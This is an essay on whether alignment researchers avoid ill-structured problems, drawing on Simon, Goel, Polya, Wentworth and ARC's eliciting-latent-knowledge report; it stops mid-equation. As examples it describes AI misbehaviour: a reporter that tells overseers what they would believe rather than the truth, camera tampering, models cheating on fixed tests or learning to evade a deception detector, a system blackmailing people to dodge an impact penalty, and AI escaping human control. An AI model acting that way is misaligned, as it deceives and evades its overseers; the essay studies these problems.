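# Why researchers retreat to tractable subproblems when facing ill-structured alignment questions

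## The complaint about alignment research and the argument behind it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act on the aims that people intend for them. Some alignment researchers complain that most of the field works on questions where progress comes easily and neglects the harder questions it exists to answer. They think this happens partly because researchers who see no way to begin on a hard question find that unpleasant and turn to something more manageable. Whether this explanation holds depends on separate claims about the problem, about people and about how a research field changes.

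### What alignment research tries to do

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three projects called "alignment". Task reliability means that a system does what its users or developers want, so a chatbot that stops inventing facts has become better aligned. Social judiciousness concerns the effects of AI systems on society, such as misinformation or discrimination. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems that are more capable than people and might pursue harmful goals and escape human control. The complaint is about takeover avoidance. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to people writing about that danger around 2016, before other academics and companies adopted it for their own purposes.

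A company can normally correct a product by having competent people look at what it does. With takeover avoidance, the system can be so much more capable than its human overseers that they may be unable to evaluate its actions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "superalignment problem". The main response is scalable oversight, a family of techniques meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system, for instance by having strong systems debate each other. These techniques might not scale to superhuman systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). As of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

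Alignment researchers also cannot directly measure what they most need to know. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) compares alignment with ordinary work on making AI more capable. To make a model more capable, researchers can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. But they cannot safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. Instead, they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about how the very capable model would behave. Experts can reasonably disagree about that judgement, and a mistake may surface only after a company has deployed the system.

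### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difficulty with a story about protecting a diamond from burglars. The diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system's core is a predictor that takes what the camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions, and computes what the camera will show afterwards. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches possible action sequences for one whose predicted footage would rate highly.

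Footage that shows a diamond gets a high rating. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, produces the same footage, and nothing in the search rules out such a plan. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too, and partly because people who must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system are already in a bad position.

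Yet the predictor has information about any tampering with the camera, because it must take that tampering into account to predict that the screen will still show a diamond afterward. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts truthfully even when no human can check the answer.

The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens, and hope that it will stay honest in the hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

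- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "in a robber's pack".
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and reports that.

In the easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score, and we can't tell from the score which one training has produced. Their answers differ when someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way no human would notice, because the translator reports the theft while the simulator reports a diamond. Any mistake by the people who label the training examples makes the problem worse, since the simulator reproduces the mistake and outscores the translator.

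Christiano and colleagues expected that within a year they would be well on the way to solving the problem, or would at least understand what made it so difficult. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes one approach, which is to find the normal reason why the diamond keeps appearing on camera, then check in each new case whether that reason still applies. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of a "reason" and thought there was a good chance that finding the reasons would be impossible.

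The follow-up also proposes simplified versions of the problem for practice. In one, a robot on a grid pushes rocks and a diamond around in front of two cameras and a pressure plate. ARC expected ordinary training to be enough here, since there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the translator in this setting. Someone could therefore solve the grid version and learn almost nothing about the vault. ARC wanted people to solve it by checking reasons, a method it thought fairly likely to carry over to harder cases. The value of working on this subproblem depends on the method people use.

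### A field without a paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic. The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in the narrower of Kuhn's senses, is a piece of past research that a whole community takes as its model. Researchers draw new questions from it, along with ways to approach them and a standard for a good answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that before a field has a paradigm, rival schools put much of their energy into arguing over fundamentals. Kuhn's example, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, is the study of light before Newton, when every writer felt forced to build the subject anew and could choose fairly freely which observations to explain.

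Alignment fits the description well enough. Jha and colleagues found that the name covers three different projects, and they argue that progress on one can set back another. For example, a model that invents fewer facts is more competent, which someone worried about AI takeover may not welcome. The researcher Nora Ammann has written a series of essays on what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress in it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) attempts to turn those reflections into rules, which mature sciences do not usually have to write down.

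Kuhn gives little support to the idea that a paradigm draws a field towards its important questions. Before a field has a paradigm, he wrote, people mostly gather the facts that "lie ready to hand", having no particular reason to seek out others. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a later chapter of the same book, he describes a paradigm as a criterion for choosing problems that "can be assumed to have solutions", which he calls puzzles, and says that a scientific community will largely refuse to admit any others. A jigsaw is a puzzle because its pieces fit together; pieces taken at random from two different boxes would not test anybody's skill. Kuhn remarks that finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace is often not a puzzle at all, largely because it may have no solution. A paradigm can even insulate a community from socially important problems that cannot be stated with the tools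 it supplies.

Kuhn thought this selectiveness was one reason established science advances so fast. It is less reassuring in a field that exists to meet an outside need, as Kuhn says medicine and technology do. If AI takeover is a real danger, alignment researchers cannot leave the question for the next century, as physicists can with theirs, and a successful paradigm for a related problem would not help them.

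The charge that researchers choose questions to suit their tools is also older than the alignment field. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) makes it against artificial intelligence as a whole, describing a "field without a paradigm" whose researchers define their questions as whatever their preferred methods can attack. This account would hold even if researchers felt no discomfort with ill-structured questions.

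### Wentworth's complaint

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a post titled *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*. It opens with an old joke about a policeman who helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there, the man says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. Wentworth holds that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists show this streetlight effect, searching where it is easy to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. He had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and speed up, but by the time of the post that hope was "basically dead" because the work that had spread was the easy kind.

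Wentworth mostly takes this claim "as given" and says the post is not meant to persuade people who reject it. A fair case would have to answer every researcher's account of why their own work matters, which Wentworth estimates would take hundreds of pages. The post instead offers an explanation of how the field reached this state, based partly on who stays in it and partly on individuals who "flinch" from the hard part. For the missing argument, it refers readers to Wentworth's earlier essays and to a review of research plans by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

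That review supports the complaint less well than it needs to. Soares describes it as a summary of a high-level view, without full arguments, and warns that he probably misunderstands some of the plans. He also judges them all by one difficulty, the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly reach far beyond its training and its alignment fails to keep up. A plan built on ELK does badly by this test because the reporter might stop tracking the system's concepts just as the system became dangerous. But Wentworth takes his example of a hard problem from ELK. An imagined newcomer, Carol, wonders how to deal with tampering without relying on accurate sensors, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier. So the two critics agree that most people are missing the hard part, but they seem to differ somewhat about what it is.

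People still make the complaint. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, describes a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm that replaced attempts to solve the central problem. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, mostly blames the pull of money and prestige, the wish to have an impact, and a community too timid to criticise powerful people, rather than flinching. Someone can therefore agree that the field has drifted from the central problem and still doubt that flinching was a major cause.

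### The five premises

Wentworth does not lay the psychological explanation out as a formal argument. Laid out that way, it needs five premises:

1. Alignment's central question is ill-structured, meaning that it lacks a definite test for a solution, a fixed set of possible steps, or both.
2. People who face ill-structured problems often move to manageable parts of them.
3. Avoidance, which is turning away from a task because of the discomfort it causes, is a main reason why they do so.
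4. This helps to explain the field's drift, a lasting shift in its work away from the questions it set out to answer.
5. The work that results is largely inconsequential.

If alignment's central question turns out to be well-structured, with a clear test of success and a known set of moves, it could still be extremely hard, as chess is, and people could still avoid it. But psychologists' findings about how people flounder in ill-structured problems would no longer apply to alignment researchers, and anyone claiming that they avoid the question would need separate evidence.

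If people do not tend to break off manageable parts of ill-structured problems, any drift toward tractable questions (those on which they can make visible progress with present methods) would have to come from recruitment or funding. People who enter the field may already prefer such questions, or funders may pay the people who do.

The psychological part of the argument depends on the premise of avoidance, which is hard to observe. One researcher gives up on the vault because thinking about it is unpleasant, another gives up after months without seeing a first step to take, and a third picks the grid as a sensible place to learn. To an observer, all three have done the same thing. Wentworth treats the reasons people give as rationalizations that follow the flinch, and adds that anyone argued out of one will promptly find another. This may well be true of some people, but it also means that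 nothing a researcher could say would count against the diagnosis, so the evidence has to come from something other than researchers' accounts of themselves. If avoidance is not a main reason, people still move to easier work, but the remedy changes, because learning to tolerate discomfort does not help someone who has soberly judged the problem to be out of reach.

Avoidance could also be common among researchers and make little difference to the field. Wentworth gives selection the larger role: people who try hard problems have no results to show and leave, while people with results stay and get funding, so the field fills up with easy work even if nobody avoids hard problems. Some of the drift may also come from using the word "alignment" for different goals. When researchers at OpenAI trained language models to follow instructions, they called it aligning the models with their users,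 which Jha and colleagues consider a different goal under the same name. If thousands of people with that goal join the field, the share of its work that concerns takeover falls without anyone avoiding the subject.

The complaint depends on the claim that the work is inconsequential. Without that claim, the argument only explains why researchers retreat to tractable problems. They could all have turned away from the hard problems in dismay and still ended up doing something useful. Wentworth allows for this in the discussion of selection, where the easy things might happen to be the right ones. Some researchers have since come to think that present methods may be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's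 Advanced Research and Invention Agency, used to put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 40–50% and now puts it at 5–8%, even if alignment research advances no further. The article itself takes the opposite view and calls some of the biggest problems far from solved.

Explaining why researchers choose easier problems also doesn't show that their work is unimportant. Someone may choose a good topic out of discomfort or a worthless one out of courage. To show that the work doesn't matter, a critic has to examine it. Wentworth estimated that this would take hundreds of pages and did not do it.

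## What makes a problem ill-structured, and whether alignment qualifies

The psychological explanation assumes that alignment's central question is ill-structured. Psychologists and computer scientists began studying ill-structured problems in the 1960s, when programs could solve puzzles but nobody knew whether the same methods could write music or design a building. The General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, could start only after someone had specified how to recognise a solution and which operations it could use, and most problems outside puzzle books do not come with those specifications.

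### Simon's six conditions

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, complained that "ill structured" was only a name for whatever was left over, much as a UFO is anything in the sky that nobody can explain. He therefore began from the other side, with six conditions that people had proposed for a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for a solution, and a machine could apply it.
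2. The solver can describe the starting point, the goal and every situation that might come up on the way.
3. The solver can describe every possible move, including illegal ones that might be worth considering.
4. Anything the solver learns about the problem fits into such a description.
5. If the problem involves acting on the real world, the description predicts exactly what each action will do.
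6. All this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

A problem is well-structured to the extent that it meets some or all of these conditions. A problem without a definite test for a solution fails the first, and one without a fixed set of possible steps fails the third and usually the second.

Even proving a theorem in formal logic, which looks like the clearest case of a well-structured problem, can fail a strict reading of the fourth condition. A mechanical proof checker can test the result, and there is no outside world to mispredict. But people who prove theorems also borrow ideas from other proofs or reason about the logic from outside it, and the strict reading would require someone to list all such resources in advance. The theorem-proving programs of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems, and people said that they lacked ingenuity. In Simon's view, using ingenuity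 generally means breaking the fourth condition.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. Every position has a best move in principle, but no player can search far enough to be sure of it, so a chess program picks the move that scores highest on an approximate measure of how good a position is. Maximising that score is a well-structured problem, but a program can solve it and still lose the game. Players also can't foresee every reply or take a move back. Simon concluded that chess is well-structured in the small, over a single move, but ill-structured in the large, over a whole game.

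Designing a house meets almost none of the conditions for a well-structured problem. An architect who isn't copying a standard plan has no definite test for a good design. The possible materials include ice and camel hide, and any list of options becomes incomplete as soon as the architect thinks of another. Drawings and models predict the finished building only roughly. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

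On this account, designing the house differs from proving the theorem mostly in how much knowledge might be relevant compared with how much the solver can attend to at once, so the boundary between ill-structured and well-structured problems depends on the solver. The house is a fairly routine job for an architect who already has a suitable plan, but not for one who wants to be original. Simon thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that the world contains no well-structured problems, "only ISPs [ill-structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers." Much of the effort goes into giving a problem structure, which the architect does part by part. Some critics went further and said that the real thinking is over once a problem has structure. Newell and Simon had replied that, if so, a person who worked through several puzzles of the same kind would find only the first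 one a problem.

### A difference of degree or of kind

Simon took his picture of the architect from Walter Reitman, a colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who drew a different lesson from similar evidence. *On fugues and functionalism* (Bell, 2020) describes how Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices imitate one theme. The transcript ran to 150 pages. The composer began with one real requirement, that the result be a fugue, and generated the rest while writing. The composer rejected one idea for a second melody because it repeated the theme, an objection that could not have arisen before the theme existed.

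Reitman tried to fit all this into the General Problem Solver, found that important parts did not fit, and built a program called Argus that could drop one part of a problem when an idea about something else came up. Simon agreed that new information from memory should be able to interrupt the solver, but he thought programmers could add this to the General Problem Solver without inventing a new kind of mechanism.

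Goel's *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (1992) makes a stronger case for a difference in kind. It examined sixteen recordings of people thinking aloud and reported on five. Three were of professionals: an architect designing an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designing a postal teller machine for it, and an instructional designer preparing a teaching package. The other two were of undergraduates working on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5.

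Explicit deduction produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle recordings and 1.3% of those in the design recordings. A student who hit a dead end learned only that the path was wrong and started again on another. The designers built on their half-formed ideas and decided for themselves when they had finished. The architect split the post office into 34 parts and followed up 7.4% of the possible connections between them, while one of the students split the puzzle into its six columns and followed up 20%. The student had little choice, because a carried digit necessarily changes the next column.

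Goel traces these differences to the kind of constraint involved. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but an architect who persuades a client to renovate their old house instead of building a new one is still doing design. The designers in the study tried to change the task to suit their expertise. Natural laws are a third kind of constraint. Nobody can negotiate the load on a beam, but it leaves most of the design open. Alignment seems to combine negotiable and non-negotiable constraints, since researchers can negotiate which question to study but not what a trained system will do.

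Five people is a very small sample, and the professionals differed from the students in experience as well as in task. They had far more of it, so expertise may explain some of the gap. Goel also concedes that the two kinds of problem are hard to tell apart at the level of single steps, the level at which Simon's theory works. People may use the same elementary steps for both, with differences appearing only over a longer stretch of work.

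Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, writing about public planning in the same year as Simon, called problems such as where to put a freeway or how to change a school curriculum "wicked". These have better and worse answers but no right ones, and each can be a symptom of another problem, as street crime might be of moral decay or a lack of opportunity. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems through the Cybernetic Concepts* treats wicked and tame as types of difficulty rather than degrees. But according to *Operationalizing the Continuum between Well-Defined and Ill-Defined Problems for Educational Technology* (Le, Loll and Pinkwart, 2013), most researchers place problems on a continuum.

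In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reviewed over four decades of research and mostly sided with Simon, with whom he had worked in 1975. He found that the same principles apply to all problems, but differently as problems become less structured. For instance, dividing a task into parts helps with both puzzles and design, but designers repeatedly return to earlier parts to improve them. Reed did not extend this conclusion to wicked problems, which he thought might need a variety of other theories.

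Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen (1995) found that people's performance on problems with a single guaranteed solution was independent of their performance on problems with several possible solutions and no guarantee. People's beliefs about what knowledge is and how they acquire it were related only to performance on the second kind. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of problem call on separate mental processes. Dörner and Funke (2017) repeat this conclusion in *Complex Problem Solving* but also point to a paper that disputes it.

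Scores on the two kinds of problem can also differ for less interesting reasons, such as the tests requiring different knowledge. Hong (1998), in *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation*, found that knowledge and skill at justifying an answer mattered for both kinds. Ill-structured problems also drew on metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and on non-cognitive factors. If this holds for research, a brilliant record in mathematics or on benchmarks is a weak guide to how well somebody will handle the problem of the vault and its diamond.

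In *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, Schraagen recorded people of varying expertise as they designed an experiment in an area they did not know. The experts still divided the problem into parts. So a researcher who breaks off a piece of an ill-structured question may simply be doing what competent people do.

### Difficult, vague and unsolvable problems

A problem can be extremely difficult and still be well-structured. Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions, and the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer needed hundreds of computers over nearly two decades to produce a program that never loses. As Reed points out, though, the legal moves and the end of a game are both clear.

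Small problems can be ill-structured too. In one puzzle, matches spell out the false equation III = III + III, and the solver must make it true by moving one match. The answer is to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign, which gives III = III = III. People found this among the hardest problems of its type until experimenters told them such a move was allowed, after which they solved it as easily as the others. Reed classes it as ill-structured because it is questionable whether the move is legal and whether the result is a proper equation.

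A vague question is badly phrased, and a single clarification is often enough to fix it. If a traveller asks how far away the coast is "in normal units", there is one right answer once we know that this means kilometres. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems*, a short teaching guide, lists unit conversion among its well-structured examples. Its ill-structured examples include determining what really happened at the Hue massacre in Vietnam. Everyone understands that question, but the difficulty is in the evidence and what people are willing to assume.

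An ill-structured problem can still be solvable. Designing a house is ill-structured, yet architects finish houses all the time. A well-structured problem can also be impossible. In one well-known puzzle, five missionaries and five cannibals have to cross a river, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. If the boat holds three, eleven crossings are enough. If it holds only two, the puzzle is impossible, although the rules and the test of success are just as clear. Calling alignment ill-structured therefore leaves open whether anyone can solve it.

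### Four alignment tasks

Alignment researchers work on tasks of very different kinds. One is ELK, the problem of the diamond in the vault. Another is to say what an aligned superintelligence would be in the first place. A third is to lower the rate at which a model cheats on a fixed test. The last is to find a feature inside a network, meaning a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to some concept, such as deception. Against Simon's conditions they come out roughly like this:

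| Condition | ELK | Saying what an aligned superintelligence would be | Lowering a cheating rate on a fixed test | Finding a feature in a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definite test | Only for failure: one good counterexample sinks a method | No: people disagree about what would count | Yes, if the scorer can recognise cheating | Partly: someone must decide how close a match is enough |
| 2. All situations describable | No: a system might picture the world in ways nobody has thought of | No | Mostly: versions of a model and their scores | Yes: the network's activity is a set of numbers |
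| 3. All moves describable | No: any training method might be worth trying | No: any concept or argument might help | Mostly: changes to training or instructions | Mostly: known search methods, with room for new ones |
| 4. New knowledge fits in | No | No: ethics, politics and computer science may all matter | Mostly, until the model cheats in a way the test misses | Partly: the network may not use the concept at all |
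| 5. Effects of actions predictable | No, and the dangerous cases are unsafe to try | No: nobody has built such a system | No, but a trial soon shows the effect | No, but researchers can alter the network and look |
| 6. Practicable effort | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Usually, depending on the size of the network |

ELK has more structure than the question of what an aligned superintelligence would be. Christiano and colleagues approached it as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a possible case where the method would produce the human simulator. They can reject a bad method on paper this way, but they can't accept a good one with confidence, because failing to find a counterexample may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

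The cheating rate resembles the chess program's approximate score. A team can solve the problem exactly as set by bringing the rate down to zero, even if the model still cheats in situations the test doesn't cover. The team could even reach zero by training the model on the test's own questions, unless the rules forbid it. The work can still be useful, since good chess programs also rely on approximate scores. But such a score is valuable only so far as it predicts the real outcome, which here is whether the model cheats outside the test.

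Finding a feature falls somewhere in between. Unlike a historian of Hue, the researcher can examine the whole network and intervene in it freely. But researchers have no agreed standard for deciding whether a pattern is "the deception feature" or just something that tends to accompany deception in the examples tried so far.

So the questions that critics such as Wentworth consider central, including ELK, seem ill-structured. But some everyday tasks in alignment research are about as well-structured as anything in science, which may be part of their appeal.

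### Whether a better formulation would change the answer

Someone who agrees with Simon could object that alignment only looks ill-structured because nobody has formulated it properly. This objection has some merit. A single sentence of instruction was enough for the matches. Reed reports that James Greeno argued in 1976 that a modest extension to the theory of well-structured problems could cover aspects of geometry proofs that people had thought typical of ill-structured problems. ELK is a formulation of a looser worry about trusting systems that know more than we do, and it at least gives researchers a way to reject bad answers.

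However, researchers have to work on the problem as it is now. A good formulation ten years from now would not give anyone a test for a solution today, and the psychological explanation is about how people behave without such a test. If the objection is right, it mainly implies that much of the work on the hard question would be searching for a formulation, and a person could spend years on that before there was anything to solve.

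A neat formulation can also be wrong. Programmers test their measure of a good chess position by playing games, and an architect learns whether a roof leaks when it rains. Simon's optimism about ill-structured problems depends on this sort of correction. He describes a robot that acts on an inaccurate picture of its surroundings, meets something unexpected and revises the picture. If an AI system escapes human control, the surprise may come too late to be useful. If training has produced the human simulator, there may be no surprise at all. Somebody would have to judge in advance whether the formulation still captures the danger, and there is no mechanical test for that.

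In Goel's study, the experimenter played the client and could say no when a designer tried to change the task. Alignment researchers often choose their own tasks, so a formulation that suits the researcher better than it fits the danger can last a long time before anyone objects.

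## When working on a part is progress and when it is retreat

Almost nobody solves an ill-structured problem by working on all of it at once, so a researcher who takes up something smaller or easier has not necessarily retreated. Four different moves can look the same from outside. With the vault and its diamond, they might go like this:

- **Dividing** the problem means splitting it into parts whose solutions would together solve the whole. One team might study how the predictor represents the diamond while another trains a reporter to read that representation.
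- **Relaxing a constraint** means dropping a requirement for now and planning to restore it. A researcher might assume that people have unlimited time to check each answer.
- **Studying a proxy** means measuring something within reach in place of something out of reach. Researchers might count how often today's models lie about facts that people can check.
- **Substituting** another question means answering a different question and treating the answer as if it settled the original. A team might make the predicted footage sharper and report that the diamond is safer.

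Dividing the original question, relaxing it or using a proxy can help researchers answer it, but each can also lead them to substitute a different question without deciding to.

### Dividing a problem

Simon's architect turns the design of a house into a series of small, well-structured tasks. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, a roof, outer walls and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. By then, the heating has a clear test, which is whether it can keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, given how much heat the walls let through. The architect did not need to have any of this in mind at the start.

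Simon warned that people who work this way tend to neglect the links between the parts. Once the architect has forgotten the reasons for an earlier solution, a later decision can undo it. The finished house may then pass every test anyone remembers to apply and still fail a requirement the design met months before. Simon thought all design work this complex has such side effects, though a good procedure limits them by dividing the task where the parts affect one another least.

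Simon's larger example is a 1923 account by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments helped settle the details, each with a fairly well-structured job, such as placing the guns or the torpedoes. Murray thought the hardest stage came when the departments found that their requirements overlapped and had to meet to agree on compromises.

Unlike the navy, which had a board that wanted a ship, a research field usually has nobody whose job is to make the parts fit. Suppose one team builds a detector for deceptive answers and another trains a model to be honest. If the second team uses the detector in training, the model may learn to get past it and keep deceiving, even if each team did its own job well.

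In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Terence Tao*), Terence Tao describes successfully dividing a problem with Ben Green. They wanted to prove that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced runs of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Tao could finish the proof if Green could show that a certain set related to the primes was random enough. Green thought this was impossible to prove and offered a weaker property, which Tao couldn't use. They went back and forth until they found a property that Green could prove and Tao could use. If Green had proved only the weaker property and moved on, his result would have been correct but wouldn't have helped prove the theorem.

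### Relaxing a constraint

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Polya advises people who are stuck to try a related problem they can solve. He calls a problem "auxiliary" if we take it up only in the hope that it will help with another. To solve x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, for example, we can substitute y for x² and solve y² − 13y + 36 = 0. That gives y = 4 or y = 9, so x is 2, −2, 3 or −3.

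Here the result of the easier problem carries over to the harder one. Sometimes the method does too. For example, the Pythagorean theorem gives the diagonal of a rectangle, and applying it again gives the diagonal of a box. ARC's grid with its rocks and diamond was supposed to be useful for its method.

Polya also suggests dropping part of a condition. One of his examples is a crossword clue, "Forward and backward part of a machine (5 letters)". We can begin by listing short names for machine parts, such as lever, screw, wheel, shaft, hinge and motor. Then we restore the requirement that the word also name a machine part when read backwards, and arrive at "rotor". The list alone would not have answered the clue. Polya therefore tells solvers to ask, before they carry out a plan, "Did you use the whole condition?"

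Polya warned that working on an auxiliary problem takes time away from the original, and that someone who changes the condition several times may lose track of the original completely. Yet he counts simply being tired of the original among the possible good reasons to pick an auxiliary problem. He also recommends finding consolation in an easier success after a failure, since it may give people the courage to attack the original problem again. Discouragement can therefore lead someone to a sensible choice of work, provided that they return to the original problem.

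Sometimes the larger problem is easier. The sum of the cubes 1 + 8 + 27 and so on is always a square. That is hard to prove on its own, but it is easier to prove the stronger claim that the sum is the square of 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, because this gives a formula that we can check from each number to the next. Polya calls this the inventor's paradox.

In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Alex Turner (2020) argues for weakening a problem's constraints in alignment research. Turner pictures a newcomer who tries to satisfy every constraint at once, gets nowhere and decides that alignment isn't for them. In Turner's view, they would do better to relax the constraints until the problem is still a little confusing but they can make some progress on it.

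In 2018 Turner was trying to define an AI system's "impact", so that designers could penalise harmful side effects. A system penalised for every broken vase will try to stop people from breaking vases. One penalised only for the breakages it is to blame for has a reason to blackmail people into breaking vases in ways that technically don't count. After an hour at a whiteboard, Turner began adding assumptions to make the problem easier. Unlimited computing power didn't help, nor did a perfect model of the world. But once he also assumed an exact description of what people want, the answer seemed almost obvious: harmful impact is a loss of the ability to get what they want. Nobody has such a description, so Turner removed the assumption and considered penalising any change in how well all sorts of goals could be achieved.

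Turner admits that he tidied up the story and that the resulting method has loopholes, but he did put back the requirement he had dropped, and that step separates relaxation from substitution. One reader commented that a key skill in AI safety is moving back and forth between asking whether we could solve a problem if we assumed something and asking whether we can assume it. Simon describes a planning method for the General Problem Solver that follows the same principle. The program would plan a solution in a simplified version of the problem, then test the plan by trying to carry it out in the full version.

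Relaxation works badly if the problem is not well-posed. Turner's example is free will. If nobody can say what would count as an answer, it is hard to say which requirement to drop. In alignment, ELK has requirements that a researcher can drop and restore, but people may not agree on any requirements for an answer to the question of what an aligned superintelligence would be.

### Proxies and substitutes

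A researcher who uses a proxy keeps the original question but changes what they observe. Alignment researchers need proxies because the real danger is unsafe to test. A team that uses a model's cheating rate on a fixed test as a proxy has to keep checking that the rate still rises and falls with cheating elsewhere.

If the team stops checking and treats the lower rate as proof of a more honest model, it has replaced its original question with a different one. This can happen in steps that each look reasonable. Researchers set out to learn whether a model will cheat, measure how often it cheats on one test, and write in their conclusion that the model now cheats less. People can also make this switch without noticing, which makes it harder to tell whether they were avoiding the original question.

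A researcher can also change the subject openly, for example by deciding that AI takeover is too hard for them and that they would rather stop chatbots from inventing facts. They have left the original question without claiming to answer it, and the new work may be worth doing for its own sake. But if most of the field did the same, the original question would be just as neglected as if they had all fooled themselves.

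### A test for retreat

Retreat means moving to an easier question because it is easier, without good reason to think its answer bears on the original. To check for such a reason, we can ask the researcher how they would use the answer to work on the original problem, and what finding would show that they couldn't.

Asking only how the answer would feed back into the original question is too lenient, because almost any work on AI might help somebody understand something that might help with alignment. Polya wants a new unknown to be both accessible and useful, like a stepping stone in a creek that is nearer than the far bank and helps us get there. A researcher who can name a finding that would count against the work has at least looked at the gap between the subproblem and the original question.

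For some of the alignment tasks already described, the answers might be:

| Work | How it would feed back | What would show that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Solving ARC's grid by checking reasons | The method might also work in harder cases | It fails as soon as the human simulator becomes easier to learn than the translator |
| Solving the grid by ordinary training | No clear answer, since ARC expected this to work on the grid anyway | Nothing, because nobody has claimed that it would carry over |
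| Lowering a cheating rate | The same training might reduce cheating in other situations | The rate falls on the test but not on new tasks that the team kept out of training |
| Finding a "deception feature" | Developers could watch it to catch a system that lies | The model deceives people while the feature stays inactive |

The test is harder to apply to people who have just started exploring, because they may have no answer to either question for weeks. Polya thinks it reasonable to try something with only some chance of being useful if nothing better turns up. Turner once spent half a year proving results about tiny artificial environments to understand why agents with different goals so often pursue the same intermediate aims, and by the end he could explain a good deal of it. It would have been silly to call this retreat after two weeks. It is fairer to suspect retreat when a researcher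 still has no answer after a year.

An articulate researcher can also name a finding that would count against the work and then never look for it. The team's later actions are better evidence than what it writes in a grant proposal, in particular whether it ran the check and whether anything changed if the check failed.

Some findings would also come too late to act on. A researcher technically passes the test even if the only way to learn that a method doesn't carry over is to use it on a superhuman system. For takeover avoidance, people have to be able to get the finding before they use the method on such a system.

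The test covers only half of the definition. It can show that a researcher has no good reason to expect the work to bear on the original question, but it can't show that they chose the work because it was easy.

### Toy models that leave out the hard part

Tao said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that mathematicians learn to cheat strategically. If ten things make a problem difficult, he recommends first solving a version with nine of them removed, since removing all ten would make the problem trivial. Mathematicians then solve a version that keeps a different difficulty, and once they can handle each one separately, they begin to combine them.

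One simplification of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water flow, removed the wrong difficulty. Mathematicians wanted to know whether water that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed at some point. Viscosity calms the flow, but the flow's own motion can carry energy into smaller and smaller regions. In two dimensions, these effects are about equally strong at small scales, and Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in the 1960s that the flow never reaches infinite speed. In three dimensions, viscosity is the weaker effect at small scales, which is why the problem was so hard. The two-dimensional version leaves out that imbalance, so her proof did not settle what happens in three dimensions.

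An altered problem can also show that a method is hopeless. For years, people tried to prove that three-dimensional flow never blows up by using viscosity and the conservation of energy, and every attempt turned out to contain a mistake. Tao (2014), in *Finite Time Blowup for an Averaged Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equation*, gave a reason why such attempts could not succeed. We can write the equation as

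∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u)

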